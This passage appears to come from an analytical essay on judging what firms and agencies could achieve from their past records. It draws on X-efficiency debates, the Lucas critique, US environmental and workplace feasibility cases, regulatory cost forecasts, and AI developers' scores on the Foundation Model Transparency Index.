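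The first of these two kinds of ignorance limits capability, and the second limits motivation. A manager who has never heard of a practice cannot decide to adopt it, whereas one who knows about it but thinks it a waste of money is unwilling to. Consultants can change both, by explaining a practice and by showing that it pays. They also put mild pressure on managers by visiting regularly and noticing when nothing has happened. So this experiment does not hold motivation completely fixed, just as the one in Gujarat did not hold resources completely fixed.

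Testing only motivation or only capability can also be misleading, because adoption depends on the share of firms that try multiplied by the share of those that succeed. Suppose that 20% of firms try a safeguard and a quarter of those succeed, so 5% have it. If a penalty raises the share trying to 80%, adoption reaches 20%. If technical help instead raises the success rate to 75%, adoption reaches 15%. With both, it reaches 60%. A government that tried only the penalty would see 80% of firms still without the safeguard and might conclude that they had refused to comply, although most of them had tried and failed.

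### Evidence from files and neighbours

Most institutions will never take part in an experiment, so investigators have to look for similar contrasts in existing records.

Internal documents are most useful for showing whether anyone tried. A budget request that the directors refused points to a lack of motivation, while a report on a funded trial that failed after 18 months points to a lack of capability. Prices can also show whether anyone tried. Duflo and colleagues heard before their experiment that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, far less than it cost to take and test the samples. An investigator could have inferred from those two figures alone that many auditors were not making a serious attempt.

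Managers' written statements about what their firm can do are less reliable because they depend on who is expected to read them. A firm fighting a new law has a reason to call the safeguard impossible, and a firm looking for investors has a reason to call it nearly finished. An admission that damages the firm's case deserves more weight. For example, a manager might email a colleague that the safeguard is "easy, but nobody will pay for it" while the firm's lobbyists say that it can't be done.

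Comparing two very similar actors can rule out some explanations. *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"* (Leibenstein, 1966) retells a report about two oil refineries in Egypt, less than half a mile apart. For many years, workers at one had been nearly twice as productive as those at the other. Then the less productive refinery got new management and began to improve quickly with the same workers. Climate, location and workforce therefore cannot explain most of the gap.

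Leibenstein suggests that the change could have come earlier if the motivation had been strong enough, but it is unclear whose motivation he means. The refinery's owners could apparently have replaced the managers sooner. The old managers may have been lazy, or they may have worked hard but been bad at the job. The refinery's recovery after they left is consistent with both. Even very similar organisations tend to have different managers, and motivation and skill usually change together when the managers do. The audit firms in Gujarat avoid this problem because each firm was compared with itself.

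### Building a feasible set from observed performers

A researcher with data on many similar institutions can use their results to estimate what each could have done. In 1957, the economist Michael Farrell proposed measuring a firm's efficiency against the best performance other firms had achieved. In 1978, Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Edwardo Rhodes turned the idea into a practical method, now called data envelopment analysis, and applied it to organisations without market prices, such as schools.

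Suppose that four agencies carry out safety reviews:

| Agency | Staff | Reviews a year |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 50 |
| C | 40 | 70 |
| D | 30 | 30 |

Agency D looks inefficient. To estimate how many reviews it could have done, the method starts with the four results in the table, which are feasible because they happened, and adds assumptions about what else must be feasible.

The weakest assumption is free disposal, which means that an agency can always do the same work with more staff. Since B did 50 reviews with 20 people, D could have done 50 with 30, if only by leaving ten idle.

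Convexity adds that any weighted average of feasible results is also feasible. Half of B plus half of C is an agency with 30 staff and 60 reviews, so D's benchmark rises to 60. In general, researchers find the benchmark by choosing weights λ for the observed agencies that make θ as large as possible, subject to:

- Σ λᵢ × reviewsᵢ ≥ θ × reviews of D
- Σ λᵢ × staffᵢ ≤ staff of D
- Σ λᵢ = 1, with no negative weights

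For D, the solution puts a weight of one half on each of B and C and gives θ = 2, which means D could have done twice as many reviews as it did.

Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes originally also assumed constant returns to scale, which means that an agency's productivity doesn't change as it grows or shrinks. B completes 2.5 reviews per person, so under that assumption D's benchmark would be 75.

Free disposal is usually safe to assume. Convexity is plausible if an agency could work like B, with 20 staff, for half the year and like C, with 40, for the other half. It is less plausible if C's results depend on a computer system that nobody can rent for six months. Constant returns are doubtful here because C has twice as many staff as B but completes only 40% more reviews, which may mean that large agencies are harder to run.

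None of these benchmarks shows whether D could do 80 reviews. The method can only combine what the four agencies have already done and, like the map of coal and gas declines, it leaves out failed attempts. If the assumptions hold, 60 is a lower bound on what D could achieve, although calling it a "frontier" makes it sound like an upper limit.

It is also a lower bound only if the records are comparable. The basic method doesn't adjust for luck. If B usually completes 40 reviews and had one exceptional year, D's benchmark under free disposal should be 40 rather than 50. D may also handle the most complicated reviews. The table doesn't show why D completes only 30. Its staff may not be trying, or they may lack something the other agencies have.

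### Slack or something unmeasured

Economists have argued about gaps like D's since Leibenstein named them. He noticed that studies of monopolies and tariffs kept finding very small losses. One estimate put the cost of monopoly in the United States at 0.07% of national product. Those studies assumed that every firm got as much as possible out of its workers and machines. Leibenstein thought the large losses came from firms failing to do this, and he called what these firms lacked X-efficiency. He wrote that motivation was a major part of X-efficiency but not the only part, so he avoided the name "motivation efficiency".

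Leibenstein's main evidence came from advisers whom the International Labour Organization had sent to factories in Asia and the Middle East. They rearranged machines, reduced waste and changed how managers paid workers. Costs often fell by more than 25%, without new capital. In Britain, 600 consulting jobs returned on average about 200% of the fees. Leibenstein admitted that nobody had shown these firms to be representative.

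Some of Leibenstein's cases could equally be explained by a lack of capability. A Swedish steelworks at Horndal got no new investment, yet its output per hour rose by about 2% a year. Leibenstein thought this suggested that the plant had been working below its potential. But the economist Kenneth Arrow had used the same steelworks in 1962 as an example of people getting better at a job by doing it. If Arrow was right, the early workers could not have matched the later ones however hard they tried.

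Leibenstein's best example comes from factories in India and Pakistan where advisers had introduced methods that worked. When advisers returned a year or more later, some of the factories had gone back to their old methods. Their managers had already used the new methods, so ignorance is a poor explanation. But the new methods may have required constant supervision that no one was available to provide once the advisers left.

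George Stigler, who led the criticism of Leibenstein's article according to *Retrospectives* (Perelman, 2011), replied in 1976 with *The Xistence of X-Efficiency*. The abstract of *X-Inefficiency Xists* (Leibenstein, 1978) summarises one of Stigler's points as the claim that X-efficiency is an illusion and really a matter of ignorance and mistakes. Stigler also argued that a firm that produces less than it could may be pursuing something else. If its employees work at a gentle pace, they produce less steel and more leisure, and making them work harder would change what the firm produces without making it more efficient.

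Apparent slack can also come from unmeasured inputs. A 2014 blog post on Perelman's article cites the economist Chad Syverson's finding that some firms survive while producing half as much as their competitors from the same measured inputs. Drawing partly on Stigler, the post lists differences that the measurements may miss, including managers' ability, workers' skills and the age of equipment.

Freedman (2002), in *The xistence of definitional economics*, concludes that Leibenstein and Stigler largely talked at cross purposes. That seems right about the word "efficiency", but Stigler's two explanations have opposite implications for what a firm could do. If employees are enjoying leisure, the firm could produce more under pressure, although the employees would be worse off. If the firm lacks good managers, pressure will achieve little until the firm hires or trains some. Both explanations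 become too easy if no evidence can count against them, since one can always suppose another hidden aim or unmeasured input.

Agency D's staff may complete only 30 reviews because they spend half their time training inspectors for other agencies, in which case D could do more reviews by doing less training. Or D may lack software that B has. Replacing D's director would not distinguish these explanations, for the same reason that the new management in Egypt did not. A more informative test would be to offer the present staff a bonus for each extra review of the same quality, and then, in a separate year, to withdraw the bonus and lend them B's software.

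## Does conduct under one set of rules show what is possible under another?

Agencies A to D all worked under the same rules, so their results show how agencies behave under those rules. People and organisations act partly in response to the rules, so a pattern that held for years under one law may disappear under the next.

Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who made it famous in 1976. Governments then used large statistical models to compare economic policies. In those models, higher inflation went together with lower unemployment, which implied that a country could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* argued that such comparisons were meaningless, even if the models forecast the next few quarters well.

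He imagined sellers who can see the price of their own goods but not the general price level. When their price rises, either demand for their goods has gone up, in which case they should produce more, or all prices have gone up, in which case they should not. They have to guess, and they base the guess on the inflation they are used to. In a simple version of his model:

output = normal output + k × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

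Suppose k is 0.5 and sellers expect 2% inflation. A year of 4% inflation then raises output by 1%, and an economist with data from this period will find a stable relationship between the two. But if the government aims for 4% every year, sellers will come to expect 4% and the gain will be 0.5 × (4 − 4), which is zero. The relationship in the data was real, but it depended on sellers not expecting the extra inflation. k would also fall if inflation became erratic, because sellers would attribute more of any price rise to inflation and change their output less.

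The standard models treated the numbers describing people's responses, usually written θ, as fixed. Lucas wrote them as θ(λ), where λ describes the policy, so that a change of policy changes the responses. Predicting the effect of a new policy then requires working out how θ varies with λ.

A chemical plant's emissions under a weak law similarly depend on how hard its managers tried to control them. They are a poor guide to its emissions under a strict law, which would give the managers more reason to try. In the short term, it is safer to assume that the plant's ability to control emissions would stay the same, since a filter removes the same share of dust under either law. But over several years, a strict law also leads firms to hire engineers and pay for research, so their ability changes along with their motivation.

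### A tax that nobody has tried

Lucas acknowledged that others had anticipated him, including the economist Jacob Marschak, who asked in 1953 how to predict the effect of a tax that had never existed. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, explains that Marschak's solution was to use buyers' responses to past price changes, since a tax also changes the price they pay.

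Suppose buyers want 100 − 10P units of a good at price P and sellers offer 10P units. Without a tax, the price is 5 and sales are 50. With a 50% tax, buyers pay 1.5P when sellers receive P, so supply equals demand when 100 − 15P = 10P. Sellers receive 4, buyers pay 6, and sales fall to 40.

This works only if buyers treat a tax like any other price increase. It also helps if past prices have been as high as 6. If they only varied between 4.50 and 5.50, the forecast depends on the assumption that demand continues in a straight line beyond the data, which is what Marschak assumed. And if the policy is unlike anything in the record, such as a tax that varies at random in an economy that has never had uncertainty, Heckman thinks past data cannot solve the problem at all.

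Heckman and Vytlacil (2005), in *Structural Equations, Treatment Effects and Econometric Policy Evaluation*, distinguish three tasks that need increasingly strong assumptions. The audit experiment in Gujarat can illustrate them.

| Task | Example | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate a past policy | Did the new audits reduce pollution at the plants that got them? | The other plants show what would have happened without the new audits |
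| Carry a policy to a new setting | Would the same audits work in another Indian state? | Plants there respond as similar plants in Gujarat did, and the data cover plants like them |
| Forecast a policy never tried | What if the state closed every plant over the limit? | The policy acts through something that has varied before, such as the cost of polluting |

Random assignment satisfies the assumption in the first row but not the others. Heckman and Vytlacil also require the policy to leave its surroundings unchanged, a condition they call autonomy. This condition may fail when a small scheme becomes a national law. If 200 plants order filters, the price may hardly move, but if 20,000 order them in the same year, the price may double and there may be too few engineers to install them.

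A new law usually belongs in the last row, at least if its penalties are unlike any in force before. Heckman (2008), in *Econometric Causality*, says that policy analysts have to solve this problem every day. But in his 1999 survey he calls the record of models built to survive a change of policy mixed at best, and says that economic data have yielded few stable parameters. The Lucas critique is therefore more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for predicting what will happen instead.

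### Matching the best performers

Lawmakers seldom have such a model, and some laws require everyone to match the best existing performers. The American Clean Air Act does this for toxic air pollutants. Since 1990 it has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits for existing plants that are at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12% of the industry's plants for which EPA has data. In an industry with fewer than 30 plants, EPA uses the best five. EPA may set stricter limits after weighing the cost, but it may not use cost to justify limits weaker than this minimum.

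In *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. EPA* (2001), a federal appeals court in Washington rejected floors that EPA had set at a level it thought any plant could reach with the best equipment. The judges held that Congress had required floors based on what the best plants "achieved", and that other plants' inability to match them did not justify a weaker floor. The floor is therefore a legal requirement whose level is based on observed performance, and a plant that cannot meet it may have to close.

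Some of the best results would also be hard for other plants to copy. In *Sierra Club v. EPA* (2007), a case about brickworks, the same court told the agency to count emission reductions from cleaner raw materials. A brickworks beside a deposit of clean clay may have low emissions without special effort or equipment. Whether a distant competitor can do as well depends on the cost of bringing in the clay.

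The best performers may also have been lucky in the year of the test. EPA tries to allow for this by adding a statistical margin, so that plants performing as well as the best ones should meet the limit nearly all the time. The margin is a sensible answer to the problem of the hospitals with no deaths, but it requires several measurements from each plant, and EPA has only a few for some plants.

A floor of this kind may change the behaviour it is based on. If managers know that this year's results will set the next limit, they have a reason not to do too well. This hardly matters for the owner of one plant among hundreds, but it could for a company that owns a third of the industry.

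### Several limits at once

EPA calculates a separate floor for each pollutant, and industries have objected that no single plant may meet them all. Take three plants, where lower numbers are better:

| Plant | Mercury | Dust |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 9 |
| Q | 9 | 1 |
| R | 5 | 5 |

If the best result in each column sets the limit, every plant has to reach 1 for both, which none has done. Data envelopment analysis would set a more cautious limit here, because it averages the records of whole plants. Averaging P and Q would show 5 and 5 to be possible, but never 1 and 1.

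The gap can be just as wide with more plants. Suppose that six of 100 plants meet each limit (roughly half of the best 12) and that a plant's results for different pollutants are unrelated. The expected number of plants that meet two given limits is 100 × 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36. For three limits, it is about 0.02.

Even if some plant has met each emission limit, a single plant may not be able to meet them all at once, because two limits can conflict. Burning fuel at a higher temperature, for example, tends to reduce carbon monoxide but increase nitrogen oxides.

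In other cases, the lack of a plant that meets every limit is little evidence that one can't be built. If P controls mercury by injecting carbon into its chimney gas and Q catches dust in fabric filters, a plant could probably do both. Perhaps none has because P's state regulated only mercury and Q's regulated only dust. The record would then reflect the old rules more than the limits of engineering, and treating it as evidence of those limits would be the mistake Lucas warned about.

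The appeals court upheld EPA's method in *U.S. Sugar Corp. v. EPA* (2016), a case about industrial boilers. The alternative, ranking whole plants, may produce weaker limits as the ranking covers more pollutants, because a plant that controls mercury very well may control everything else poorly. The court had to decide only whether the statute allowed EPA's approach. Whether a boiler can meet all the limits together is an engineering question, and the best evidence would be a working plant that combines the controls, or a test of whether one control interferes with another.

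### "Capable of being done"

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires limits on toxic substances that protect workers' health "to the extent feasible". In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited exposure to cotton dust, which causes brown lung disease in textile workers. The industry sued, arguing that OSHA should have shown that the benefits were in reasonable proportion to the costs.

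In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), the Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Brennan used the dictionary definition of "feasible", "capable of being done, executed, or effected". He reasoned that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it put workers' health above everything except what would make that protection unachievable. A rule could therefore be feasible even if its costs exceeded its benefits.

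This is close to Stemplowska's view that cost is different from difficulty, though OSHA still had to consider whether the industry could pay. The Court accepted its finding that textile manufacturing as a whole would stay profitable and competitive. In an earlier case about lead, *United Steelworkers v. Marshall* (1980), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. had made the test more specific by requiring OSHA to show a reasonable possibility that a typical firm could develop and install controls that met the limit in most of its operations. Because the test is based on what a typical firm can do, a rule can be feasible for an industry even if it is infeasible for some of its firms.

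Justice Rehnquist, in dissent, called the feasibility phrase a "legislative mirage" because he thought it was so vague that Congress had left the real decision to the agency. His complaint is hard to dismiss, since a limit that would bankrupt 5% of firms and one that would bankrupt 40% are both "capable of being done", and the dictionary definition is no basis for choosing between them.

Justice Stewart objected more narrowly that OSHA had no good evidence of the cost. It had relied on an industry estimate for a less strict standard and assumed that the industry's exaggeration would roughly offset the extra cost of its own stricter one. A 1995 review by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment put the actual cost at less than a third of OSHA's estimate. The cost was lower partly because mills replaced old machines with faster ones that also released less dust. They would have bought some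 of these anyway, so it is debatable how much of the expense to attribute to the rule.

### Limits that no car could meet

In 1970, Congress required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976. No car in production came close to meeting these standards. Lee Iacocca, then a Ford executive, warned that the bill could end American car production after 1 January 1975.

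The lack of a precedent was weak evidence, because American manufacturers had little reason to try. In 1969 the Justice Department had accused them of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. They settled the case without admitting to such an agreement.

The act let EPA postpone the limits by a year if the technology was not available. EPA refused in 1972, and the manufacturers went to court. In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the judges compared the risk that wrongly granting a delay would leave cars somewhat dirtier for a year with the risk that wrongly refusing one might shut down a large part of the country's biggest industry. They sent the decision back to EPA, which granted the delay. Congress and EPA then postponed the limits several more times.

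| Limit (grams per mile) | Original model year | Model year it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons, 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide, 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with waivers for some cars until 1983 |
| Nitrogen oxides, 0.4 | 1976 | Phased in from 1994 to 1996 |

Both sides can find support in this history. Manufacturers said they could not meet the full limits on time, and most of them did not. But General Motors also said in 1972 that catalytic converters might halt its production, and most 1975 cars had them while production continued. The interim limits, though weaker than the original ones, were strict enough to bring about the main technical change.

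We can't be sure that the original deadlines were infeasible, because the government relaxed them before anyone had to meet them. Honda's new engine passed EPA's tests for the 1975 limits in 1972 without a catalytic converter. American companies replied that a design for a small car would not work on a large one, so Honda rebuilt the engine of a Chevrolet Impala, which also passed. These results are good evidence that one company could meet two of the three limits in a few test cars, but weaker evidence that General Motors could have redesigned millions of engines in two years.

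Catalytic converters also depended on another industry. Lead in petrol ruins them, so they were of little use until the EPA made large filling stations sell unleaded petrol from July 1974. In 1970, whether car manufacturers could meet the limits therefore depended on what the oil companies would be required to do.

### Vinyl chloride

In January 1974 the chemical company B.F. Goodrich announced that several workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of a rare liver cancer. They had worked with vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic. The legal limit for the gas in workplace air was 500 parts per million. In October OSHA reduced it to an average of one part per million over an eight-hour day.

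OSHA's own consultants had doubted that manufacturers could reach that level, and estimated that even approaching it would cost about $1 billion. A study for the industry assumed that PVC production would stop, and estimated possible losses of $65 billion or more and up to 2.2 million jobs. The industry challenged the rule in court and lost. In *Society of the Plastics Industry v. OSHA* (1975), the judges held that the agency could require improvements on existing technology and was not limited to what the industry already did.

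Most manufacturers complied within about two years, and the predicted collapse did not happen. They sealed leaks, cleaned the reactors with jets of water instead of sending workers inside, and stripped leftover gas out of the plastic, which also saved raw material. Later estimates of the cost were roughly a quarter of the consultants' $1 billion.

This rule went more smoothly than the one for cars because it affected a few dozen plants, and the changes were mostly improvements to familiar techniques. The deaths had also made companies fear lawsuits, so they had a strong reason to comply besides OSHA's penalties. Car manufacturers, by contrast, had to put new devices into millions of vehicles that customers would drive and neglect for years.

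The study of lost jobs calculated what would happen if the industry could not comply, but people quoted the result as the cost of the rule, a mistake that is easy to repeat. The result was evidence about how important PVC was to the economy and had no bearing on whether anyone could seal a reactor.

### Is carbon capture "adequately demonstrated"?

Congress set a different test for EPA's limits on greenhouse gases from power plants. EPA must base them on the best system for reducing emissions that has been "adequately demonstrated", taking cost into account. Judges in the 1970s allowed EPA to project how a technology would develop, as long as it did not merely speculate.

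In April 2024, under President Biden, EPA decided that capturing 90% of a plant's carbon dioxide met this test. It required coal plants whose owners planned to run them into the 2040s, and new gas plants that run most of the time, to meet a limit based on that rate by 2032. In September 2026, under President Trump, EPA concluded that 90% capture had not been adequately demonstrated. According to National Law Review's *EPA Repeals Power Plant Carbon Pollution Standards* (2026), it also found the cost unreasonable and the 2032 deadline unachievable for existing coal plants.

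The two decisions relied largely on the same few plants. At Boundary Dam in Canada, a coal unit has captured carbon dioxide since 2014. Its equipment was designed to remove 90%, but over the years it has captured well under that share of the unit's emissions, because of breakdowns and because some of the gas bypasses it. Petra Nova in Texas removed about 92% of the carbon dioxide from the gas it treated, but it treated only part of the gas from one large coal unit. Its owners used the carbon dioxide to extract oil, and they shut the plant down in 2020 after the price of oil fell. It restarted in 2023.

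This record is quite good evidence that the equipment can remove 90% of the carbon dioxide from the gas that passes through it. It is much weaker evidence that a whole coal plant can capture 90% of its emissions year after year. Two plants can hardly show that dozens could do so by the beginning of 2032, since they would all need pipelines and storage sites at about the same time. People on both sides say that carbon capture "works" or "doesn't work" without specifying which of these claims they mean.

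A group of states supported the repeal in a letter to EPA, saying that carbon capture was not yet adequately demonstrated and cost too much (Iowa Attorney General, 2025). The environmental groups CATF and NRDC (2025) defended the earlier finding in their comments on the repeal. They pointed out that EPA had not questioned whether companies can transport and store carbon dioxide, and accused the agency of inventing a new standard for what counts as a demonstration.

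NRDC's *Cheat Sheet on the EPA’s Repeal of Power Plant Carbon Emissions* raises a better objection. Even if EPA is right that 90% is out of reach, it could have considered 80% or 75%. Rejecting those rates along with 90% would be the mistake that Southwood found in arguments about a carbon-neutral economy. A weaker rule might also have failed, since the problems of cost and pipelines would remain, but EPA's finding about 90% doesn't show that it would have.

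The small number of plants is also hard to interpret. Kazlou and colleagues found that most planned capture projects failed, but American power companies could legally keep emitting without capturing carbon. A binding limit on emissions would have given them more reason to build capture plants.

The legal position was still unsettled in early October 2026. EPA (2025) proposed repealing all greenhouse gas limits for power plants, with a narrower repeal as the alternative. The agency adopted the narrower repeal on 14 September 2026. EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Standards and Guidelines for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants* lists a further proposal from the same day to remove the remaining limits. That proposal rests on the argument that EPA lacks the legal authority to regulate these emissions, so adopting it would not establish what power plants can do.

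The narrower repeal takes effect on 16 November, according to National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules, Punts Questions of Broader Authority* (2026). Until EPA goes further, a 2015 standard requires new coal plants to capture part of their carbon dioxide. Environmental and public health groups had sued by 18 September (Gopal, 2026, *Environmental and Public Health Groups Sue Over the Trump EPA’s Latest Attempt*). Sorg (2026), in *21 States Sue EPA to Reinstate Climate Pollution Rules for Power Plants*, described a suit by 21 states two weeks later.

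### Predicted and actual costs

People who think that regulation always turns out cheaper than expected often cite cotton dust and vinyl chloride. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) examines whether these cases are typical by comparing forecasts with later studies for 28 rules, mostly from EPA and OSHA. It counts a forecast as accurate if it was within about 25% of the later figure.

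The forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 of the 28 rules and too low for three. The rest were accurate or impossible to classify. But total cost depends on both the cost of each unit of pollution control and the number of units. Suppose an agency expects 1,000 plants to install a $1 million filter, and only 600 do so. The total cost is 40% below the forecast, even though the agency got the price of a filter right.

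This is roughly what Harrington and his colleagues found. For EPA and OSHA rules, estimates of unit cost were often accurate, and were too low about as often as too high. Agencies had misjudged how many plants would need to act, or some plants had not complied. If a rule costs less because firms ignore it, it also does less good, and its low cost is not evidence that compliance was easy. Unit costs are therefore better evidence of what firms can do, and they give much less support to the idea that regulators are too pessimistic.

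Rules that used economic incentives were an exception, since forecasts of their unit costs were consistently too high. The best-known example is the trading scheme for sulphur dioxide from American power stations. Before it began, some forecasts put the price of a permit to emit one ton at several hundred dollars, and industry estimates were as high as $1,500. For most of the 1990s the price was under $200. Power companies could look for the cheapest way to comply, and many switched to low-sulphur coal from the western states. Cheaper rail transport, which had nothing to do with the scheme, had made that coal more attractive.

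People who cite the study often forget two limits. It mainly tested government agencies' forecasts, so it doesn't show how much industry exaggerates. It also covered only rules that someone had later studied, which makes them a convenience sample rather than a representative one.

Later reviews have made the picture less clear. In 2005 the White House budget office examined 47 federal rules and found that agencies had overstated the ratio of benefits to costs more often than they had understated it. Harrington reviewed a larger set of rules in 2006 and found that agencies tended to overestimate both costs and benefits, with no clear bias in the ratio. The economist R. David Simpson reviewed the evidence in 2014 and thought the samples were too small and unrepresentative to establish that regulators overestimate costs. Around the same time, economists at EPA tried to reconstruct the costs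 of a handful of rules in detail. They found that reliable figures were hard to get even with the agency's help, because firms do not separately record what they did only because of a rule.

### The rules that were never tested

All these studies leave out rules that regulators abandoned. Suppose an industry says 100 proposed rules are infeasible and is right about 40 of them. Regulators are reasonably well informed, so they drop 30 of the 40 infeasible rules, along with 10 of the 60 feasible ones by mistake. Firms manage to comply with 50 of the remaining 60 rules. A historian who studies only those 60 will conclude that the industry was wrong 83% of the time, when it was wrong 60% of the time.

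In 1990, for example, California required that 2% of the cars large manufacturers sold there in 1998 produce no emissions, which in practice meant electric cars. Manufacturers said that batteries were not good enough. A panel of battery experts largely agreed, and in 1996 the state dropped the requirement for the first few years, so nobody can compare the predicted cost of the 1998 target with the actual cost. The same will be true of 90% carbon capture if EPA's repeal of the 2024 standards survives. EPA estimates that the repeal will save $310 billion, according to Mondaq's *Power Plants See Fewer Emissions Regulations As EPA Repeals Greenhouse Gas Limits*, but no later study can check that figure if the standards never take effect.

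Selection can also work in the other direction, because agencies are more likely to adopt a rule if they have underestimated its cost. Underestimates should therefore be more common among adopted rules than among all proposals. But Harrington and his colleagues found few underestimates of total cost, so this kind of selection cannot explain their main result. Agencies also often weaken a proposal after industry objects. Comparing the forecast for the original draft with the cost of the weaker final rule makes the forecast seem too high even if it was correct.

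### Why firms exaggerate, and when they are right

A firm that expects a new rule has a reason to overstate how hard it will be to comply. The rule will be weaker or later if the regulator believes the firm, and the firm usually loses very little if the regulator doesn't, because companies aren't fined for pessimistic forecasts. The regulator often depends on the firm for information about the firm's own plants, so it can't easily check the claim.

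Some pessimistic estimates are sincere. Before a rule exists, a firm has little reason to pay engineers to find a cheap way of complying with it, so it bases its estimate on methods it already knows. The PVC manufacturers may have sincerely believed that they could not reach one part per million, since they had never needed to find out. The Lucas critique applies to firms' knowledge too, since even an honest forecast made under the old rules can be a poor guide to what a firm will learn under the new ones.

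Other companies may have the opposite bias. A firm that makes catalytic converters gains from a law that requires them, so it has reason to describe them as ready. A competitor that has already solved the problem may want the rule to be strict. Honda was useful to EPA partly because it stood to gain by showing that the limits were achievable, and it had a car that EPA could test. Rival claims don't automatically cancel out, but a regulator can check them.

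People who say that an industry cannot meet a new requirement are sometimes right. In 2007 Congress required fuel companies to use rising amounts of cellulosic biofuel, which is made from grass, wood and crop waste. The target for 2012 was 500 million gallons. Hardly any factories existed, so EPA cut the figure to less than 9 million, and the oil industry said that even this was far too high. Producers made about 20,000 gallons that year.

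The target was supposed to force companies to develop new technology, as the car limits had done, but the duty fell on oil refiners, who had to buy the fuel or pay for credits, rather than on the firms that had to learn how to make it. In *American Petroleum Institute v. EPA* (2013), the Washington appeals court threw out EPA's figure for 2012. The judges observed that a penalty on refiners does little to make biofuel producers succeed. Car manufacturers in 1970 could redesign their own engines, whereas refiners could mostly just offer to buy a fuel that nobody was selling.

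## What does the record of AI developers show about what they can do?

AI developers have mostly been free to decide what they publish about their models, much as hospitals in the surgeons' registry decide whether to publish their death rates. A foundation model is a large AI model that companies can build many products on, such as the models behind ChatGPT. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a Stanford-led team started in 2023, gives a developer one point for each of 100 items it publishes about its main model. The items include how much energy the training used, what the developer pays people who prepare training data, and how it tests for risks.

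*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) covers the index's first two editions, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers the third.

| Edition | How the researchers got their information | Developers | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Searched public sources | 10 | 37 | 54 |
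| May 2024 | Asked developers for reports | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | Reports from seven developers, searches for the other six | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The first two editions used the same 100 indicators. The third, which appears to be the latest as of early October 2026, replaced or changed 91 of them. The paper by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) is the journal version of the same study.

### Eighty-two precedents and a top score of 54

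In 2023, 82 indicators were each met by at least one developer, but no single developer met more than 54. A company that matched the best disclosure on every item would have scored 82. EPA's limits for several pollutants raised the same problem of joint feasibility, but it is milder here because publishing wages does not stop a company from also publishing its energy use.

Some facts reveal more in combination. Google told the researchers in 2025 that competitors might work out its methods if they knew how much computation a model took, along with its size, architecture and a summary of its training data. This gives Google a reason not to publish everything, but it doesn't show that Google would fail if it tried.

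No developer met the other 18 indicators. If each of the ten developers had published information on a random 37 of the 100 indicators, the chance that all ten left out a given one would be 0.63^10, or about 1%, so we would expect only one indicator that nobody met. The developers evidently left out the same things. This suggests a common obstacle, but they may have lacked the information or shared reasons for withholding it.

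By May 2024 at least one developer met each of 96 indicators, so at least 14 of the 18 gaps had closed in seven months. Developers may already have met some of these indicators earlier, because the second edition covered six new developers and a search of public sources can miss information. In 2025 the researchers ran an AI agent alongside their own search for six companies, and it found relevant information they had overlooked on an average of 13 indicators per company.

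### What happened when someone asked

For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked 19 developers to report on all 100 indicators, and 14 agreed. On average, each disclosed previously unpublished information on 16.6 indicators. All eight developers that took part in both editions improved their scores, by an average of 19 points.

AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, gained 50 points with the same model that the researchers had scored in 2023, so it must already have had most of the information or been able to put it together within a few months. This is fairly strong evidence that its low score in 2023 was due to a lack of motivation (which here includes never having had a reason to bother). OpenAI also reported on the same model as before but gained only one point. Its small gain is much harder to interpret, because a polite request from academics may have been too weak an incentive.

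Bommasani and colleagues concluded that their findings "affirm that greater transparency is feasible in the foundation model ecosystem". This is right for the developers that took part and the items they published, since a developer does not publish a table of energy figures by accident. But each developer decides for itself what to publish, and five of the 19 did not report. The average score for all 19 would have been 43 if those five had scored zero and 69 if they had scored 100.

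The new disclosures were probably the easiest to make. Several companies revealed that they used no human labour to create training data, which they could admit without harming themselves. Developers made very little progress on letting outsiders examine their training data or on publishing tests of their safety measures.

The 2025 edition contains a smaller version of the same test. The researchers sent each company its draft score and invited corrections, and scores then rose by almost ten points on average. Some of the increase came from clarification, but companies could hardly have gained much new capability in the weeks between the draft and final scores.

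### Why the 2025 average is hard to compare

The average score fell by 17 points in 2025, but Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, explains that the team had also made several indicators harder to satisfy. For example, a developer had previously earned a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but now had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

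The information was also worse, because only seven of the 23 companies the researchers contacted sent reports, and the researchers compiled the rest themselves. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others. One reason is that outsiders cannot find facts a company has never published. The companies that declined may also be more secretive in general.

Wan and colleagues checked the second explanation with six indicators that depend on something public, such as open code or terms of use, which a search can hardly miss. Companies that reported met 4.6 of the six on average, and those that declined met 3.5. The companies that declined thus scored about a quarter lower on these indicators, compared with about half lower on the whole Index. They seem more secretive, but not by enough to explain their low scores.

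Two of the nine developers that appeared in both 2024 and 2025 improved their scores despite the stricter rules. IBM rose from 64 to 95, and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72. OpenAI fell from 49 to 35, and Meta's score roughly halved.

### Figures that companies stopped publishing

When a company publishes a figure one year and withholds it the next, the change is unusually good evidence about its motivation, because companies rarely lose the ability to produce a figure. In 2024 AI21 Labs published how much computation its training had used, with estimates of the energy use and carbon emissions. In 2025 it published none of these figures and wrote instead that its computing suppliers had their own sustainability programmes.

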